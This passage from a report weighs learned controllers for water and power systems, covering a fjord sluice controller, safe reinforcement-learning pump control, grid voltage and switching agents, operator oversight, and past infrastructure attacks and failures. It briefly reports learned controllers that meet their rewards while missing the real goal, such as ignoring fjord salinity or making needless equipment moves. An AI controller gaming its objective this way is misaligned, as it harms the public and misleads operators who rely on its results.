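Salinity is probably the most important omission, because low salinity has recently damaged the fjord. In the first seven months of 2019, after heavy runoff and weak westerly winds, the fjord was less salty than at any time in the previous 20 years. Kystdirektoratet reports that only a few sampling sites still had significant numbers of living sand mussels, which filter the water, and that algae flourished. Gerts (2023) concluded that better operation of the gates could have prevented the low salinity. The learned controller follows the wind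 rule for letting in sea water, but is not rewarded for keeping the fjord salty enough. It could meet every requirement in the study while the mussels died, much as the first dosing agent at Drayton Valley saved coagulant by ignoring organic matter. The researchers left salinity out partly because it is measured only weekly, which is too infrequent for a strategy that changes every six hours.

Kristjansen and colleagues deal with their model's imperfections by refreshing it often and improving it. New forecasts and measured levels correct its starting point, which prevents some errors from building up, but they don't correct its equations. *The Ringkoebing Fjord sluice model* describes another simulation of the fjord, which its makers had to revise after changes to the harbour affected the exchange of water with the sea. Kristjansen and colleagues plan to add salinity, a sloping water surface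 and a better river model, as well as a shield.

### A pump controller that learns without a network model

Ledesma (2022) tried to control pumping without a model of the network in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, an Aalborg doctoral thesis. Many small towns pump drinking water into a raised tank, whose level helps to set the pressure in the pipes. Too much pressure causes bursts, while a low tank leaves little reserve. Optimal controllers usually need a detailed model of the pipes and demand, which small utilities can't easily afford to build and maintain. Ledesma's controller instead uses the measured tank level and the daily pattern of demand to learn how much to pump, and keeps adapting as new data arrive.

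The early version of the controller had no separate protection. In a simulation that started with an arbitrary strategy, the tank fell to its minimum level during the first 15 days, before the controller learned a better strategy. No town could accept that, so Ledesma added a safety filter that predicts the tank level one step ahead. If the predicted level is within its limits, the filter passes the learned command to the pump. If not, it calculates a safer flow. The prediction needs a rough model with a guess at the tank's size and the average demand, so only the learning works without a model.

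Ledesma tested the system on a small laboratory copy of the network in Bjerringbro, a Danish town, built with real pumps, pipes and valves. In the first test of the filter, the tank level still crossed the safety limit because the rough model didn't match the equipment. Ledesma then added a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns the rough model's errors and estimates the uncertainty in its own corrections. The filter now keeps a margin from the limit that grows with this uncertainty. In an example with invented numbers, if the lower limit is 100 millimetres and the predicted level is 104, the filter rejects the command when the margin is 8 millimetres but accepts it once more data have cut the margin to 2.

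For the next test, Ledesma gave the filter a tank size that was 40% of the true value and a demand that was half the true value. The predictions had nearly settled after three hours and the pumping strategy after eight. From the sixth hour to the end of the 15-hour test, the water level stayed within its limits, and the filter intervened only to keep the stored water fresh.

The software sets the margin to zero when it exceeds half the distance between the upper and lower limits, because otherwise the software might find no permitted flow. The filter therefore makes no allowance for uncertainty when the uncertainty is greatest. The controller also has to keep varying the pump flow slightly to learn, even while the filter is correcting it. Ledesma accepts some risk of crossing the limits so that the controller learns better.

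Looking one step ahead is enough only if the pump can correct the level within that step, as Ledesma assumes. In the laboratory, a step lasted one minute. The same filter would fail at Ringkøbing Fjord, where draining might have to start a day before the water reached its limit. By the time a ten-minute prediction showed a violation, the sea could already be too high for water to drain through the gates.

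## Voltage and line loading on the electricity grid

Opening a switch in an electricity substation changes the flow on lines many kilometres away almost at once. Grid engineers therefore leave the fastest decisions to devices beside the equipment that act on their own. Researchers have given learned controllers the slower tasks of holding voltage within limits and relieving overloaded lines by switching. In most public cases, these controllers have run only in simulation or on live data without direct control of the equipment.

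### Two jobs for a grid controller

Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 "per unit" on a 220-kilovolt line is 231 kilovolts. High voltage can damage equipment, and very low voltage can lead to a blackout. A control centre mainly adjusts voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. The centre can change generators' voltage setpoints, switch capacitor banks on or off, or adjust the taps that set a transformer's ratio.

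A line that carries too much current heats up and sags. Power divides among all available routes according to their impedance, or opposition to current, so operators can't directly choose its path. If 300 megawatts flow between two towns by two routes, and route B has twice the impedance of route A, then route A carries 200 megawatts and route B carries 100. If route A's limit is 180, operators could pay power stations to change their output, which is called redispatch. They could also open a coupler, a switch that joins two busbars (the conductors to which a substation's lines connect), so that some of the power takes a longer path. If this raises route A's impedance by half, the flows become about 171 and 129 megawatts, which brings route A within its limit.

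*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) points out that redispatch is expensive, whereas switching costs almost nothing. But operators also want the grid to pass the N-1 test, which requires that no line overload if any single component fails. The grid in this example fails the test whether the coupler is open or closed, because losing either route would put all 300 megawatts on the other.

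### Relays that disconnect a line

A protection relay measures the current at one end of a line, and often the voltage too. If the readings indicate a fault, such as a tree touching the line, the relay opens a circuit breaker. On a high-voltage line this usually takes about a tenth of a second. The relay is a safety function with its own measurements and logic, and it operates without approval from the control room or an optimiser.

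Some relays wait longer when the excess current is small. A common rule for the delay in seconds is:

t = T × 0.14 / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, Iₛ is the threshold, and T is a setting that engineers choose. With T at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second if the current is twice the threshold, and after about 0.3 seconds if it is ten times the threshold. Engineers stagger these delays so that the relay nearest the fault acts first and disconnects as few customers as possible.

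When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to the remaining lines and may overload them until their relays trip too. Doing nothing about an overload can therefore start a wider blackout. Switching also carries a risk, because it can change how much current a fault would draw. A relay set for the old layout may then act too slowly or trip unnecessarily.

### Voltage control without learning

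Control centres automated voltage control long before reinforcement learning. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes the three levels of control that France, Italy and China have used. Regulators on the generators respond within seconds to hold the local voltage. Zone controllers adjust reactive power over several minutes to hold the voltage at selected substations. An optimiser resets those substations' targets every 15 minutes to several hours to reduce losses while staying within safety limits. If the optimiser stops, the other two levels can keep working with their last targets.

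Many US utilities also use software to optimise voltage on feeders, the local lines that supply streets and houses. Voltage falls along a feeder, so it has to start high enough for the last house. Lowering the starting voltage saves energy, and the software uses a model and sensor readings to work out how far the utility can lower it. The software then sends setpoints to regulators and capacitor banks. Each of these devices has its own controller with stored settings, and engineers can program the controller to return to those settings if the software's messages stop.

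If the controller loses its link to the voltage sensor at the end of the line, the feeder should switch to a stored voltage higher than the optimised one. In an invented example, each house needs at least 114 volts, the optimiser sets the start of the feeder to 118, and the line loses 3. If the link fails and the feeder stays at 118 while the loss grows to 6 volts at the evening peak, the last house gets 112. A stored setting of 122 would give it 116. The utility would lose the energy saving but wouldn't need a working sensor.

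The software and sensors also cost money. In 2018 North Carolina's regulators refused to let Duke Energy recover the cost of such a system, according to E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient*.

A utility can avoid the live link by optimising the local settings in advance. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) does this for solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Each inverter follows a fixed line relating voltage to reactive power, and the optimiser chooses the line's slope. The researchers tested the method on data from a Vermont feeder with 209 household loads and 30 solar sites, but didn't install it. The method guarantees stability only in a simplified model of the feeder. An operator would have no central controller to interrupt, but correcting a bad slope would mean updating the inverters.

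### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grid Mind, a learned voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a Californian research institute belonging to China's State Grid. In *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), the agent suggests an action and predicts its effect, and a supervisor verifies the suggestion before anyone carries it out. Shi and Wang expected the agent to assist operators in the medium term and to run the grid in the long term.

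The first test used a standard simulated network with 14 nodes and varied the load between 60% and 120% of normal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that these loads never pushed the voltage too low, and that the agent had learned two sets of generator setpoints that worked for every scenario. An engineer could have stored those settings without any learning, so the test was easier than it looked.

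*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype that its developers installed in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and chose an action in under 20 milliseconds. It covered the high-voltage network of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants. The agent used the voltages and line flows to choose one voltage setpoint for each plant. It had to keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and reduce losses by at least 0.5%.

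The reward also affected how the agent weighed losses. When no limit was broken, the agent gained 60 points for cutting losses by 1%, lost 1.5 points for raising them by 1%, and lost 100 points for raising them by 2% or more.

Over six weeks the system collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The agent found valid setpoints for 99.41% of them, leaving about 43 without a full solution. Of 1,019 snapshots with a voltage outside its limits, the agent corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. Losses were on average 3.6% lower after the agent acted.

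The Jiangsu system ran on live data, but the published results don't show that it controlled the generators. The figures come from power-flow calculations, not from measurements taken after the generators had moved. The developers were still working on a separate pilot in which the agent would switch capacitors and reactors directly.

The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. The developers added two further passes of the same data, shuffled everything and set aside a fifth for testing. If those passes were plain copies, about 96% of the test snapshots also appeared in the training set. Even without copies, two snapshots taken five minutes apart are often nearly identical.

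### Daily retraining in East China

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic* reports tests of the same method in a provincial control centre in East China. The agents worked on top of the centre's automatic voltage and generation control.

| Task | Result in tests |
|---|---|
| Hold voltage | Corrected every violation in at most two steps |
| Hold voltage and cut losses | Corrected every violation; losses fell by about 1% |
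| Keep five busy corridors below 90% of their limits | Succeeded in at most three steps, changing generator output by up to 5% |
| Keep all major lines within limits | Succeeded in at most four steps, changing generator output by up to 8% |

The centre's own power-flow software calculated these results too. In the published design, it also checks each action against current conditions before anyone carries it out. This check is a useful safeguard, but, like speed matching on Interstate 24, it can fail because of the same faulty data that affects the agent.

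The Jiangsu developers updated their agents twice a week, and the East China researchers recommend daily updates. On Interstate 24, each new release runs in the background for about a month before it controls the signs. With daily updates, a grid operator would have about 30 new versions in that month, so it would need to test much faster or install new versions less often.

The East China researchers also suggest that the agents could help when the traditional controls fail or are under maintenance. This reverses the Simplex arrangement, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. The control centre would then need another fallback in case the agents failed too.

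### Tests in New England and Texas

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only simulations to examine three questions that grid operators had raised.

- **Wrong model:** They trained agents on a 200-node network with errors of up to 20% in the lines' impedance, then tested them on the correct network. Voltage control still worked well, though losses sometimes rose.
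- **Unfamiliar outages:** On a model of New England's grid, an agent trained on 20 outages faced ten new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage in one step each time.
- **Unnecessary actions:** An agent with no reward for restraint moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. When the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone, it made fewer moves.

The outage result is encouraging, but ten selected outages are a small sample for a grid with thousands of lines and other connections.

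One AI controller has controlled real equipment at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes the software, which coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices. The researchers first connected it to real inverters and a simulated grid, partly to test the effect of late messages. They then tried it at a wind research site and on a Texas Tech University microgrid, a small local grid that includes a data centre.

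The researchers ran the controller for one day and left it off for another. Voltage at the site usually runs about 5% high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. The announcement gives no figure for the improvement, and the weather and demand may have differed between the two days. The day without the controller shows that the site could run without it, but not what happens if the software fails halfway through a command.

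Ordinary municipal utilities seem more cautious. *AI and Utilities* (American Public Power Association, 2026) lists dozens of AI uses by US public utilities, including load forecasting, customer chatbots and pole inspection, but none that sets a voltage or operates a switch.

### Switching as a competition

France's transmission operator, RTE, has used contests called Learning to Run a Power Network to develop agents for relieving overloaded lines. An agent runs a simulated grid, and the game ends if the grid fails. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the 2020 winners came from the technology company Baidu and had no expertise in power systems. Even so, the organisers wanted AI assistants for operators, not full autonomy.

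The 2021 contest therefore tested whether an agent could send the operator an alarm when it had little confidence in its proposed actions (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). Each alarm used part of an attention budget, so an agent couldn't protect its score by raising alarms constantly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that if the grid failed, the agent earned points for an alarm raised at a suitable time beforehand, and more if the alarm named the correct area out of three.

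One team's alarm went off when its agent couldn't solve an overload. The runners-up's alarm combined hand-written rules with a neural network. Both can warn an operator about a problem the agent detects. An agent that is confident in a wrong action may give no warning, so the operator still needs separate alarms for line loading.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts a learned switching agent to work as an assistant. When a line overloads, the software compares switching with redispatch and picks whichever lowers the highest line load more. If neither clears the overload, it tries combining them. Operators can make it favour redispatch unless switching is much better, which lets them influence many recommendations without reviewing each one.

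Such agents have succeeded in simulation but may not be ready for a real grid. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with RTE and other grid operators, finds that existing methods still struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits.

### TenneT's shortlist of switching plans

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, already uses a tool in its control room that recommends switching plans for the next day. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes this model-based optimiser, which covers nine substations on part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flow of power.

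A plan gives the layout of the substations at each hour. At most three couplers may be open at once. If each substation has one coupler, there are 129 ways to choose which to open. If each split substation could then connect its lines in ten ways (a made-up figure), there would be 87,690 layouts to check for each hour.

The software narrows these down in four steps:

1. It calculates line loads for every permitted layout with a fast approximation, both with all components working and after each single failure.
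2. It keeps layouts that stay within their limits for many hours.
3. It treats each layout at each hour as a point on a map. The cost of moving between points depends on line loads and the amount of switching, and the software finds the cheapest route through the day. It repeats the search with different weights on those costs.
4. It groups similar plans, selects about 20 to 30 and checks them with the detailed simulator that operators normally use.

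Simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion.

The full calculation took too long, and operators needed time to understand each unfamiliar plan, so TenneT's first control-room version gave them a fixed shortlist of plans and recalculated only the effects of those plans for the next day. Engineers review the list with operators less often, for example once a month. Operators prefer the default layout, with every coupler closed, whenever it is feasible. If the tool fails, they can still plan with that layout, their own switching options and redispatch.

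AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure, uses GridOptions as one of its cases. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes GridOptions as a system in which AI assists but a person keeps full control. The project also funded *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), which used TenneT data to find all the best trade-offs among a permitted set of full-day plans, without learning. This result weakens the case for a learned controller in day-ahead planning, at least when the permitted set is small enough. One may be more useful close to real time, when the exact method could be too slow.

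Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed switching tools and found that they were still in test environments or gave control rooms limited support. Some US grid operators have gone further. *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the federal energy regulator had approved the Southwest Power Pool's plan. A similar approach had saved the neighbouring Midcontinent market nearly $100 million that year.

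### What an operator's approval adds

Marot, Donnot and colleagues argued in 2021 that grids need such high reliability that operators would remain in charge of actions for the foreseeable future. An operator may know things missing from the software's model, such as that a switch is stuck or that a crew is working at a substation. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such knowledge by asking operators whether they would use proposed layouts and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. These constraints improve the tool, but they are based on past objections and won't cover every new situation.

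However, an operator may approve a recommendation without checking it independently. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warned in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators already faced more information, uncertainty and software. When an overloaded line is minutes from getting too hot, an operator may have time to check only the tool's own prediction. If that prediction assumes the wrong switch position, the operator's approval repeats the mistake.

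Frequent decisions make operator approval harder. A system that sends new voltage setpoints every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. If 99.41% of those setpoints offered a full solution, as in Jiangsu, fewer than two a day would not. A power-flow check can find most of these cases more reliably than a tired operator. The operator's judgement would matter more for errors in the model itself, but finding those takes independent information and time.

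TenneT's operators have more time because they choose a plan the evening before. They also see several options with the evidence for each, which encourages more thought than a single "accept" button. Someone still has to watch conditions the next day, because the plan may not suit an unexpected outage.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. They all completed 11 small tasks, some with help, and scored 90 out of 100 on average. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three of them also rated the tool, giving it 92 for usability and reporting almost no workload. The researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results on the tasks, so the ratings may be too favorable.

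The study shows that operators can use the tool, but not that it improves their decisions. It had no comparison group, no stressful situations and no poor recommendations for operators to catch. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a more suitable design. Participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and only one group received AI suggestions about the cause of a coming failure and the steps to take. A similar grid experiment could mix wrong recommendations with good ones and measure how many operators reject the wrong ones before a line trips.

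## Incidents in which operators lost control or took it back

Operators of water and power systems have lost control of their equipment several times in the past two decades because of attacks and ordinary faults. In several of the cases below, staff restored the service by hand within hours but needed days or months to repair the automation. None of the published accounts mentions a learned controller, and there seems to be no public case of one causing a city to lose control of its water, power or traffic signals. That is weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers run real equipment and utilities rarely publish their faults. The incidents are still relevant because a city that switches off a learned controller relies on the same PLCs, hand switches and staff.

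### Attacks on more than 100 US water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack targeted control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a state announcement relayed in the City of Minnetonka's *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack* (2026). The first national figure came a month later, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 water and wastewater systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA counted targeted systems, whether or not service suffered. One utility can own several systems, so the number of utilities may be below the 100 in the headline.

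*100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (Alger, 2026) lists confirmed attacks in states including Alabama, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Dakota. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* puts the total at a dozen or more states.

In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported that attackers had locked operators out of some PLCs and disconnected others, which led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". The same day, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) added that utilities had reported lost pressure and flooding. The damage depended on the PLC's model, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

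Few of the utilities have described their own experience. WNOV (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reported that the public knew the names of only four of the roughly 30 Minnesota systems, because the state classed the rest as "nonpublic". It briefly describes the South St. Paul incident. Fuller accounts exist for Braham (ASIS International, *OT Experts Call For More Controls*), Plymouth (CCX Media, *One Week Later*, 2026), Maple Plain (City of Maple Plain, *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26*, 2026) and Clayton County, near Atlanta (Williams, *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, 2026).

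| Utility | What failed | Effect on customers | Manual operation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | Well supplying the water tower | None lost water | Yes | Plant restarted in about 90 minutes |
| Plymouth | 14 sewage lift stations; readings from two water towers | None reported | Yes, throughout the system | Systems running again within about a week |
| Maple Plain | Some automatic control of the water system | None | Staff used contingency procedures | Local emergency ended after two days |
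| South St. Paul | Some automatic control of drinking water | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Clayton County | A pump station | Low pressure or no water for some; boil-water notice | Not stated | Pressure back in about three hours; notice lifted the next day |

Braham restarted its water plant quickly after the attack, but the plant was still disconnected from the internet eight days later. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant while the water tower supplied the town's roughly 1,700 residents. The tower usually holds two days' drinking water. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the restart took a couple of hours and followed a switch to manual control of the pump. According to *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026), staff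 could change the treatment only by going inside the plant.

Clayton County had less time to respond. Its water authority serves more than 250,000 people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026). When the pump station failed at about 1 a.m., some customers lost pressure before crews could act. Lost pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so customers had to boil their water until laboratory tests came back. As a result, the three-hour failure affected them for more than a day. The authority has said only that unauthorised activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure.

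### When the PLC itself is affected

In the earlier pumping station example, the PLC took over when the optimiser hung. That wouldn't have helped much in the July attack, because the attackers interfered with the PLCs, which usually run the fallback controller and the safety guard.

The FBI and EPA report that utilities could no longer monitor connected equipment, which "in some cases" also lost function. Some PLCs therefore probably kept running their programs while control room staff could not monitor them. This may be tolerable for a while at a sewage lift station, because the pump still starts when the water reaches a set level and a crew can visit to check. If the PLC has stopped, the station depends on whatever works without it, such as a hand switch or separate float switches. Michael Thompson, Plymouth's public works director, told CCX Media that sewage could have backed up into basements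 if the city had not found the problem quickly.

A PLC that runs an altered program is more dangerous. At least one organisation told the FBI that it had found unexpected differences in PLC logic at several sites. A CISA advisory from 22 July, before the main wave, warned that tampering could let systems become unsafe "without notifying operators of the anomalies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An operator whose screen looks normal has no reason to override anything. The altered program could also remove the limit on a chemical dose, so that the PLC would act on a bad setpoint from a learned controller. A handheld test of the water could reveal the problem because it doesn't use the PLC's readings.

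Restoring a backup is quick only if the backup is clean. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check it for malicious logic before loading it. They also recommend checking the program on the PLC and then keeping its key switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes. The check comes first because the switch locks in whatever program the PLC holds. A utility with a learned controller would also need a trusted copy of the controller, including its neural network and its limits. If the controller adapts while in service, a month-old copy will be out of date.

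### Who carried out the July attacks

US officials suspected Iran, with which the United States was at war, but had not formally blamed it when McLaughlin wrote on 12 August. On 22 July, CISA (2026) and its partners had updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated attacks on PLCs, but it covered earlier incidents. A report by the National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* noted the similar timing and left the question to federal investigators.

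*The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that CyberAv3ngers, a group believed to have links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. McLaughlin had found no such claim, so it probably came later. As CSIS notes, Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate their attacks, so a claim alone proves little. On 2 September, The National (2026) reported another CISA warning that did not name Iran.

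By 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) was describing CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on US water utilities. Government and private experts have linked the group to Iran, but that link is not a public US finding that Iran ordered the attacks in July.

An operator with a failed pump has to respond in much the same way whoever is responsible. But the operator needs to know early whether the failure was deliberate, because an attack would make the backups and the utility's other sites suspect too. Clayton County's water authority treated its failure as a pump station fault, at least in public, for a week before announcing that an attack might have caused it.

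### A lost radio link in Maple Plain

Maple Plain lost water pressure on 11 July, 16 days before the attack. The City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026) attributes the loss to a failed radio link between the water tower and the treatment plant, combined with communication alarms that someone had disabled. The city issued a boil-water notice and lifted it the next day, after tests found no bacteria. This failure affected residents more than the attack on 27 July, when staff kept the water flowing.

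The two events aren't a controlled comparison, because they may have affected different equipment and the city had just made corrections after the first. Its staff also knew on 27 July that something was wrong, whereas on 11 July the alarms that should have alerted them were off. A utility with a good fallback can still lose pressure if nobody knows the fallback is needed. Tulsa's watchdog, described earlier, also leaves the operator's alarm off until someone enables it.

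In another Twin Cities case, the automatic response to lost communication made the failure worse. FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure* explains that the computer controlling the Golden Valley water tower stopped communicating. Valves at each location then closed automatically and cut the sites off from the rest of the system. Pressure fell, and residents had to boil their water until tests cleared it a day later. Closing a valve is a sensible safe state for a burst pipe or an overflowing tower but can be the wrong one for low pressure, and engineers have to choose the safe state before they know which fault will occur.

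### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. McLaughlin describes this as the start of a series of Russian attacks on the country's grid. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

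The lines and transformers had survived, so closing the breakers was enough to restore supply. Restoring the control system took far longer. In February 2016, two months after the attack, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, reported that all three companies were still working under constrained operations. They could supply their customers but had lost part of their ability to monitor and control the network remotely.

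Manual restoration worked because the companies had people who could reach the substations and knew how to operate them. A grid with more automation and fewer field crews might have taken longer to restore. Crews have to close breakers in a sensible order, because reconnecting too much demand at once can overload a line and trip its relay. Without a working control-room display, someone has to coordinate the order by telephone or radio.

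A learned controller that chose switching actions would have been of little use in those six hours, because the companies had lost both the substation measurements it needs and the ability to send commands back.

### An attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers installed malware, later called Triton, on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The safety system was there to shut the process down if, for instance, pressure became dangerous. In charges published in 2022, the US Justice Department said that Triton was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice.

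The security company FireEye, which investigated, found that the safety controllers' redundant processors had compared their programs and failed the check. The controllers then brought the process to a safe state, as designed. Operators lost production, but there was no explosion or toxic release. The US charges don't include how long the plant took to restart.

Julian Gutmanis, an engineer who helped with the response, has said that staff treated the first shutdown, in June, as an ordinary equipment fault. They restarted the plant with a compromised safety system, and investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown, in August. An automatic shutdown is therefore not enough protection unless someone finds out why it happened before switching the equipment back on. A learned controller that resumes by itself as soon as its heartbeat returns skips that investigation.

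Triton showed that attackers can target the last layer of protection, and it is no longer an isolated case. Geller reports that CyberAv3ngers has begun a new campaign against water and energy sites in the United States and Britain. According to research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, the group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. Geller gives no figures for lost service. IEC 62443, covered in the next section, includes rules for protecting essential functions against this kind of loss.

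The plant in Saudi Arabia could stop, but a sewage station has to keep pumping, so a city would need a second way to run the pumps that doesn't depend on the tripped safety controller.

### A setpoint in Florida and a valve in Norway

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide change from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Plants use small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but high concentrations cause burns. The operator immediately changed the setpoint back. The county sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the problem first.

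It is now doubtful that the event was an attack, though officials announced it as one and it became a standard example of the danger to water utilities. In 2023 the FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the change. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, attributed it to an employee's mistake and called it a non-event.

Either way, the operator noticed the wrong value on a screen and corrected it within minutes, and normal dosing resumed. A fixed upper limit in the PLC would protect against a repeat, because it would reject 11,100 whether the value came from an intruder, a typing mistake or a badly trained agent. The Oldsmar incident is a good reason to have such limits, but we can learn little from it about how often water plants are attacked.

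On 7 April 2025, intruders fully opened a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. Nobody was watching closely, and the valve stayed open for about four hours before staff stopped the flow. Norway's police security service later attributed the intrusion to pro-Russian hackers. The valve released about 500 litres a second more than required, or roughly 7,200 cubic metres of excess water in all. The riverbed could reportedly carry about 20,000 litres a second, so nobody was harmed.

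Most of those four hours appear to have passed before anyone knew. Once staff noticed the open valve, they could fix the problem by closing it. At a site with a narrower river or houses on the bank, the delay in noticing could have mattered more than the speed of the repair. An alarm that compared measured flow with required flow would detect this fault whether an intruder, a broken actuator or a learned controller had opened the valve.

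### Polish wind farms that kept generating

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, reported a month later that the farms had lost communication with the grid operators but kept generating. The heating plant also kept supplying its customers despite an attempt to destroy data on its computers.

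Local control kept the turbines and solar panels running, but the grid operators could no longer monitor the farms or tell them to change their output. The grid can absorb that on an ordinary winter day. When a windy night coincides with low demand, though, operators may need some farms to generate less, and a farm that can't receive the command will keep generating as before. The operator might then have to disconnect it at a substation, if the breaker there has a separate communications link or a crew nearby.

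Customers noticed nothing, but the attack damaged control equipment at the sites, so counting only lost electricity would understate the harm. Engineers have to repair or replace such equipment before they can control the farms remotely again, which can take much longer than restarting a hung server.

A small British generator stopped completely in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) repeats a newspaper report that the generator was down for four days. The British government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said that the wider energy system was never at risk. Other power stations can usually replace a small generator's output, so shutdown is an acceptable safe state. Braham, by contrast, has no second treatment plant, and its tower would have been empty after two days.

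### The reservoir that overflowed at Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, pumps water uphill at night and releases it when demand is high. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the upper reservoir; no attacker was involved. Water ran over the wall, washed away the embankment behind it and opened a breach. More than a billion gallons poured down the mountain and destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, whose family survived. The plant did not return to service until 2010.

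The pumps should have stopped automatically. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated and found that the level gauges had come loose from their fixings and were reading too low. When gauges read low, the water rises past the intended stopping level by the amount of the error before the pumps stop. To use invented figures, if the pumps are set to stop when the water is 60 centimetres below the top of the wall and the gauges read 90 centimetres low, the pumps won't stop until the water is 30 centimetres above the top. The water will spill over the wall before then, and might never rise high enough to stop the pumps.

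A separate pair of probes was supposed to catch this by stopping the pumps if water touched them. The probes worked electrically and did not rely on the faulty gauges. But the top of the wall had settled unevenly, and the probes sat higher than its lowest point, so water began to escape there before it could reach them.

The investigators also found that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet. Engineers sometimes choose this arrangement to avoid false alarms, but it makes the pumps more likely to keep running when they should stop. If each probe has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, a system that needs both probes will fail about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for a system that needs only one. At Taum Sauk, the probes were set so high that either arrangement would probably have failed.

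An operator could have stopped the pumps remotely at any time, but the display showed room to spare. Staff had known since the autumn that the gauges were reading low and had lowered the stop level to allow for it, but the gauges then moved further. A learned controller would have received the same readings and done no better, unless it compared them with the amount of water pumped and flagged the disagreement.

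Engineers could have found the fault in the backup by measuring the height of the probes against the lowest part of the wall, which would have shown that the probes could not protect it. Touching a wet cloth to each probe would have confirmed only that the circuit worked.

### Can utilities still run by hand?

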